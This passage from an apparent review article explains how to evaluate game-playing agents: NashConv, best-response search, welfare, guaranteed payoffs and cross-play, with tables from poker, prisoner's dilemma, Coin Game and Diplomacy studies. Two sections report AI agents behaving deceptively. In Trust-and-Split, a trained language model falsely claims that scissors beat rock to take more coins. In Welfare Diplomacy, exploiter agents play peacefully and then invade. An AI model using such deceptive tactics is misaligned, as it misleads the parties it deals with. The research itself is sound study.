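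Game trees quickly become too large for this. Leduc poker has fewer than 10,000 states, but Rudolph and colleagues worked with five games that have between 236 million and 29 billion. One is liar's dice, in which two players bluff about hidden dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn.

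| Game | States | Situations a player can distinguish | Seconds per best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 |
| Dark hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 |

OpenSpiel's standard method ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 GB. Rudolph and colleagues avoided this by using the sequence form, which lists each player's possible sequences of moves instead of every combination of the players' moves and chance events. This takes roughly a thousandth of the space. Their program calculates each sequence's payoff against the fixed opponent, then finds the best choices in a single backward pass.

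Exact scores made it possible to test the common belief that methods designed for games with hidden information outperform general-purpose ones. Across 7,000 training runs, general-purpose methods such as PPO did at least as well as several specialized methods. Earlier papers had mostly reported exact scores only for small games like Leduc poker and had compared agents in larger games by playing them against each other.

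All five games are two-player zero-sum, but the search for a best response can also be used in other games, because it maximises one player's payoff against fixed policies. Ganzfried computes exact best responses in three-player poker by solving a linear program for each player.

### Training an opponent instead

When a game is too large to calculate NashConv exactly, researchers freeze all the agents except one and train that one to improve its payoff. The improvement is an estimate of its deviation gain. If the training misses the best deviation, the estimate tends to be too low, which makes the profile look closer to equilibrium than it is.

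*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of search can matter. It uses Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players with private preferences divide books, hats and basketballs. A single player can face about 13 trillion distinguishable situations. The paper compares DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, with methods that also plan ahead while guessing the partner's preferences.

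DQN eventually caught up with some of the planning methods against a partner that moved at random, but it still earned less than those methods after 20,000 games against a stronger partner trained by self-play. A researcher who relied on DQN to find deviations from the stronger partner's profile would have underestimated the gain from deviating.

Even a simple deviation can be hard to find. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, a player trained against a conditional cooperator has to learn to defect only in the last round. If it explores by defecting at random in 5% of rounds, only about one game in 160 will reach the last round with cooperation intact. In most games, defecting will seem to be a mistake. The search could easily return cooperation as the best response and give the profile a score of 0 instead of 4.

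Researchers estimate payoffs from a limited number of games, so sampling noise can push the score up or down. Some also count negative estimates of an agent's deviation gain as zero, since the true gain cannot be negative. This raises the average score, because when an agent's true gain is zero, overestimates still raise the score but underestimates no longer lower it.

### A score of zero that missed a large gain

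Adalat and colleagues used a trained search of this kind in eight general-sum games. Each agent's payoff was its probability of achieving a goal that unfolded over time, such as reaching a target without colliding with anyone. The researchers considered gains below 0.05 negligible.

To estimate each deviation gain, they froze the other agents and continued training one agent with the same learning method. The extra training was less than 1% of the original amount in every game. In the apple-harvesting game, the agents had trained for about 200,000 steps, and each round of extra training lasted 1,536 steps, or about one and a half full-length episodes.

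| Game | How often each player succeeded | Approximate NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Guard keeps an intruder from a goal | 97.9%, 2.0% | 0.000 |
| Guard tries to catch an intruder | 0.0%, 100.0% | 0.000 |
| Guard keeps two intruders from a goal | 1.1%, 97.5%, 97.5% | 0.008 |
| Guard tries to catch two intruders | 3.0%, 96.9%, 96.9% | 0.002 |
| Collecting coins of one's own colour first | 50.7%, 50.3% | 0.044 |
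| Repeated stag hunt | 100.0%, 100.0% | 0.000 |
| Harvesting apples without being hit | 81.7%, 60.8%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.206 |
| Claiming territory first | 92.3%, 5.4% | 0.031 |

Adalat and colleagues warn that these scores do not certify an approximate equilibrium. They estimated the gains in the coin, apple and territory games from only 32 episodes per training run. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error for each gain is about 0.52 with two agents and 0.56 with four, more than ten times their tolerance. The actual errors are probably smaller, because these margins allow for the worst case, but by the same formula, guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 with two agents would take about 3,500 episodes.

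The paper's other figures show that at least one of the low scores is wrong. In the game where a guard tries to catch one intruder, Adalat and colleagues calculated that the intruder can push the guard's chance of success no lower than about 13%. A guard playing a best response would therefore succeed at least about 13% of the time against any intruder. The trained guard almost never succeeded, so its deviation gain must be about 0.13 or more, but the search reported 0.000.

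A likely reason is that a guard who never catches the intruder never receives a reward, so a short search has almost nothing to learn from. But the score of 0.000 in the stag hunt is believable, because both players already succeeded every time and could not improve.

An evaluator can make the same check in any game where an agent's security level is known. A best response earns at least the security level, so if the agent earns less, NashConv is at least as large as the shortfall. If a deviation remains profitable in newly played games, NashConv is also at least as large as the gain from that deviation. Failing to find a profitable deviation does not show that NashConv is low, so an approximate NashConv means little unless the researchers report how they searched and for how long.

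## Testing robustness and cooperativeness directly

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave among other agents needs several tests, because each answers a different question.

| Question | Test | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a self-interested player break the arrangement? | NashConv | It adds up what each player could gain by changing its own policy. | It leaves out what that change would do to the others. |
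| Do the players do well together? | Welfare | It combines the players' payoffs into one number, such as their total. | It gives no warning that a player could profit by leaving the arrangement. |
| How badly could a partner hurt the agent? | Guaranteed payoff | It is what the agent expects against the partner that is worst for it. | It ignores how likely anyone is to behave that way. |
| Will the agent give way under pressure? | Play against a leader | It is what the agent earns against a partner that commits first or plans around the agent's learning. | It covers only the leaders that the evaluator thought to include. |
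| Will the agent get on with strangers? | Cross-play | It averages the agent's payoff over partners from other training runs. | The result depends on who is in the pool of partners. |

The pressure test differs for learning and frozen agents. A learning agent adapts to its partner, so the evaluator pairs it with a leader such as Bully. When the agent is frozen, a self-interested partner can't change its policy and can do no better than study it and best-respond. The frozen agent is therefore the leader and can earn at most its Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get from a best-responding follower. Joint-policy correlation summarizes cross-play results as the share of their payoff that agents lose by swapping partners.

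### The repeated prisoner's dilemma under each test

In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, these tests distinguish three simple strategies. All figures are long-run averages per round. NashConv and the payoff are computed for each strategy paired with a copy of itself.

| Strategy | NashConv | Payoff with a copy | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff against a best-responding partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
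| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Against tit for tat, which copies its partner's last move, a partner earns 3 per round by cooperating, 2.5 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and barely more than 1 by always defecting. Cooperating is therefore the best response, and NashConv is zero. Tit for tat loses 1 point in the opening round to a partner that always defects, which has a negligible effect on its average in a long game.

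Tit for tat has the same NashConv and guaranteed payoff as always defecting, and it earns the same payoff with a copy of itself as always cooperating does. An evaluator therefore needs the column for the payoff with a copy and at least one of the other two to tell all three strategies apart.

Cross-play gives a different ranking. If each strategy plays the other two, always defecting averages 3 per round, tit for tat 2 and always cooperating 1.5. Always defecting comes first because it earns 5 per round against always cooperating. Against only tit-for-tat players, it would earn 1, while tit for tat would earn 3. Recording the partners' payoffs also helps, since the partners of always defecting average 0.5 and those of always cooperating average 4.

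Tit for tat also has a weakness that does not appear in the table. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. If both occasionally make mistakes, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25 in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. An evaluator can detect this weakness by adding random errors to the test games.

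### When the guaranteed payoff is uninformative

The guaranteed payoff can distinguish between policies only if the agent's choices affect the worst case. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes games in which the opponent has a punishing move that hurts the agent whatever the agent does. Suppose the partner in the assurance game could also choose sabotage, which gives the agent −10 regardless of its action. Every policy would then guarantee −10, so none would have any worst-case loss.

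Damer and Gini measure three payoffs: against the behaviour the agent predicts, against a best-responding opponent, and against the worst possible opponent. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

w × payoff against the prediction + (1 − w) × payoff against a best response

while keeping the guaranteed payoff within r of the security level. The weight w expresses confidence in the prediction, and r is the worst-case loss that the agent's designer will accept.

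In the original assurance game, an agent allowed no worst-case loss must always defect. A best-responding partner will defect too, so the agent gets 1. If the designer allows a loss of 0.6 and sets w to zero, the agent can cooperate 60% of the time. The partner's best response is then to cooperate, which raises the agent's expected payoff to 2.6, but the agent's guaranteed payoff falls from 1 to 0.4.

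Real partners may neither best-respond perfectly nor do as much harm as possible. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) models opponents who choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. In its main model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 1, a partner facing a cooperator in the assurance game would defect about 27% of the time, and the cooperator would average about 2.2 instead of 3.

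Milec and colleagues define exploitability only for two-player zero-sum games. In general-sum games, where different equilibria can have different payoffs, they report what the agent earns against best-responding and error-prone opponents.

### Criteria for agents that learn

A learning agent has no fixed policy to evaluate, so a test has to specify what it should earn and how quickly. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for two-player repeated games:

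- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent from a chosen class, the agent's average payoff comes within ε of what a best response would earn.
- **Compatibility:** with a copy of itself, the agent comes within ε of its lowest payoff at any Pareto-efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- **Safety:** against everyone else, the agent comes within ε of its security level.

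The agent must meet these requirements with high probability, after a number of rounds that does not grow too fast as ε shrinks or the game gets larger.

Earlier criteria required learners to settle on a stationary policy, which chooses actions with the same probabilities every round. Powers and Shoham object that such criteria concern how an agent plays instead of what it earns. The criteria would rule out tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

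The strength of the compatibility requirement depends on the game. Compatibility requires a payoff of 3 in the assurance game, where mutual cooperation is the only Pareto-efficient equilibrium. In chicken it requires only 1.5, the payoff of the player who yields, and in the prisoner's dilemma only 1. The last two figures equal the security levels, so compatibility adds nothing to safety in those two games.

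The choice of target class matters even more. If the class contains only stationary opponents, an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma meets all three requirements, because defection is the best response to each of them. Tit for tat fails, since it earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 5. If the class also includes tit for tat, the agent that always defects fails too, because it earns 1 against tit for tat when it could earn 3.

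Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm that meets the requirements for stationary opponents. It starts with BullyMixed, a version of Bully that can commit to randomized policies. If the opponent looks stationary, the algorithm switches to a best response. Otherwise, it keeps playing BullyMixed if that has been working, or best-responds to recent play if not. Whenever its average payoff drops below its security level, it falls back on its maximin policy.

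In a tournament over many types of games, the algorithm usually did better than earlier learners. When each program played a copy of itself, the algorithm came a close second and the two Bully programs came near the bottom. But the algorithm always yielded to BullyMixed, so BullyMixed got the better outcome in games like chicken. The first criterion requires this, because BullyMixed is stationary and yielding is the best response to it. An agent can therefore satisfy all three criteria and still fail the pressure test.

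### Training a partner to exploit the agent

For a frozen agent, the pressure test requires a partner that is good at finding weaknesses. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid. Each coin belongs to one player, and taking the other player's coins hurts them.

Aghajohari and colleagues tested agents trained with POLA, a method in which an agent predicts a few steps of its partner's learning and tries to steer that learning towards cooperation. A partner that optimises for longer may find weaknesses that those few steps do not reveal. To look for such weaknesses, the researchers used tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a game against the agent before choosing each move. The searching partner defected against POLA agents and earned more than it would have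 from full cooperation.

Best Response Shaping trains an agent against a "detective", a neural network that learns to best-respond to many different agents. The detective simulates the next few steps to estimate how the current agent would react to each possible move. The agent adjusts its policy to account for the detective's response, so it can learn that retaliating against defection makes cooperation more attractive.

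| Partner | Best Response Shaping agent's payoff | POLA agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| A partner that always defects | −0.11 | −0.03 |

For comparison, two unconditional cooperators earn 0.34 each, and an unconditional cooperator earns −0.31 against a defector. The new agents cooperated almost fully with copies of themselves and with the searching partner. But POLA agents did better against the constant defector, so testing only against this simple opponent would have reversed the ranking of the two methods. The comparison uses three training runs of the new method and six of POLA.

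Aghajohari and colleagues trained each agent with a copy of itself as well as against the detective. In a symmetric game, training with a copy has the same effect as rewarding both players for their total payoff. Agents trained only against the detective still learned to defect first and then copy their partner in a short repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In the long version of the game, such an agent would do very well against a best-responding partner, which would accept the first defection and then cooperate, for an average payoff of 3 per round. But two of these agents would defect forever and earn 1 each per round. Either could gain 2 per round by starting to cooperate, so their NashConv would be 4, the same as for two unconditional cooperators. Here the high NashConv comes from a missed chance to cooperate.

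#### Language models as targets

Piche and colleagues applied the same kind of test to language models in Trust-and-Split, a game in which players exchange messages and divide coins. Each player's hidden rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a coin is worth 10 or 1 to that player. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen, much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The smaller model learned to take more than its share, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

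When they repeated the training against a frozen agent that had learned through Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate instead. They also compared three kinds of trained agents directly:

| Agent trained on | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff (the defector) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
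| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues tested robustness by experiment and write that an analytic worst-case guarantee is "not straightforward to define in general-sum games". The security level is easy to calculate in this game, though. A player that always claims every coin receives at least half of them, worth 27.5 on average, and a partner that does the same can limit it to that amount. Against defectors, the Advantage Alignment agent fell 1.3 short of this level, and the agent trained on total payoff fell 10 short. It is harder to find the messages that would do a language model the most damage.

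### Welfare and exploitability in Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) measures joint benefit and stability separately in a larger game. Standard Diplomacy has a single winner, so the total payoff is a poor measure of cooperation. In the paper's version, each player earns points every year equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus its number of military units, and tries to maximise its own points over a fixed number of years. Disarming raises a player's score but tempts its neighbours to invade.

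A proof for a simplified board with at least six players shows that the players can agree to disarm in almost any year and enforce the agreement by punishing anyone who breaks it. These agreements are all equilibria, so each has a NashConv of zero. Distinguishing them requires a measure of welfare, because everyone earns more if disarmament comes earlier.

For the full game, Mukobi and colleagues used the geometric mean of the players' yearly points, which falls when payoffs are unequal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, steady cooperation scores 3. The pattern that gives one player 1.5 and the other 4 scores about 2.4, although its ordinary average is 2.75.

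They then tested whether one or two players could profit by attacking. Their exploiters started as peaceful GPT-4 agents. The exploiters switched to a program trained for standard Diplomacy and invaded once the other players had few units left, or after three years. Near the end, they disarmed again to collect points.

GPT-4 had the highest welfare among the language models, but a single player could gain by exploiting its peaceful behaviour. The GPT-4 agents left themselves undefended and kept attributing peaceful motives to players who were already attacking. GPT-4's good results with copies of itself therefore depended on no player exploiting it.

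Like NashConv, the exploitability score measures the exploiters' gain, not the damage to their victims. With two exploiters, it counts the gain of the less successful one. Two exploiters captured more territory than one, but the score fell because they had to share the territory. An evaluator would also need to report the peaceful players' points to show how much they suffered. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the exact scores are uncertain.

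### Grading language models by distance from equilibrium

Several recent evaluations treat closeness to equilibrium as a sign of good strategic reasoning. This makes most sense in two-player zero-sum games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a model a payoff table and has it write both players' policies. The reward is 1 minus NashConv divided by twice the range of payoffs. In matching pennies, where payoffs run from −1 to 1, a pair of policies with a NashConv of 0.2 would earn 0.95. A high reward means both policies are nearly safe, but it does not show how the model would respond to an opponent, because the model writes both policies itself.

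*GENSTRAT* (2026) instead reports matches between ten language models and exact equilibrium policies in 27 solved games. No model beat the equilibrium, and the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. One model played about as well as the equilibrium, but no model randomised in the same way. In matching pennies, every policy breaks even on average against an opponent who shows heads half the time, so breaking even against an equilibrium policy does not make a player safe from exploitation.

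Researchers can also compare a model's individual moves with those of a reference equilibrium. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) does this for small betting games, and notes that the distance between them does not measure how much value the model lost to its opponent. A game may also have more than one equilibrium, as in Kuhn poker, where Leal's two algorithms settled on different bluffing rates. A model that followed one of these equilibria perfectly would seem to be making mistakes if compared with the other.

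In general-sum games, measuring distance from equilibrium can count cooperation as an error. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) scored models in six games by how closely they followed the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score is the defection rate. Two models that both cooperated would earn 40 points each, compared with 25 each if both defected, but their rationality score would be zero.

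Most models scored below humans, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the games were too complex for them. But four of the six games were prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games, where the score is the share of selfish choices. A low average could therefore reflect deliberate cooperation rather than difficulty with the game. Almost all the models did better than humans in a separate part of the benchmark, which scored cooperation and coordination by the payoffs achieved.

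Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, treat the same behaviour as a success. Their score is 0 for the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, 1 for the best possible total and −1 for the worst. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, the two methods rank the outcomes in opposite orders:

| Outcome | Zhou and colleagues: average rationality | Sinishaw and colleagues: joint payoff |
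|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |
| One defects | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both cooperate | 0 | 1 |

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models did very badly when the players needed to choose different actions, because copies of the same model tended to make the same choice.

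The researchers told each model that its partner was running the same model, so the results do not show how it would treat an unknown partner. Prompt wording can also affect cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that models tend to cooperate instead of approaching equilibrium when the prompt asks them to consider several rounds and mentions that the game is not zero-sum.

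Both kinds of score are valid if the researcher describes them accurately. A high defection rate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma shows that a model usually picks the move that maximises its own payoff. A high joint payoff shows that copies of the model do well together. A researcher would have to test the model with different partners to learn whether it is safe to deploy among other agents.

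### Why NashConv belongs among the tests

NashConv can show that an apparently successful arrangement depends on players ignoring their own interests. Two unconditional cooperators have the same welfare and guaranteed payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as in the assurance game, since each earns 3 and is guaranteed 0 in both. But their NashConv is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, where either player would gain by defecting, and 0 in the assurance game, where neither would.

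This shows a developer where an agreement needs protection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the developer could replace unconditional cooperation with tit for tat, a change that a developer looking only at welfare would have no reason to make. This test depends on a good search for deviations, because a weak search can miss a profitable one. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to their own scores.

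A search for deviations also produces a partner that the evaluator can use for the pressure test with little extra work. The same games measure both the partner's gain and the agent's loss, which can be very different. In Trust-and-Split, a defector facing an agent trained on total payoff earned only 0.7 more than a cooperator would have, but the agent's own payoff fell by 32.4, or almost two thirds. Even a partner that took every coin would average only 55, about 5 more than from cooperating, so an evaluator who recorded only the partner's gain would find little incentive to defect and miss the agent's large loss.
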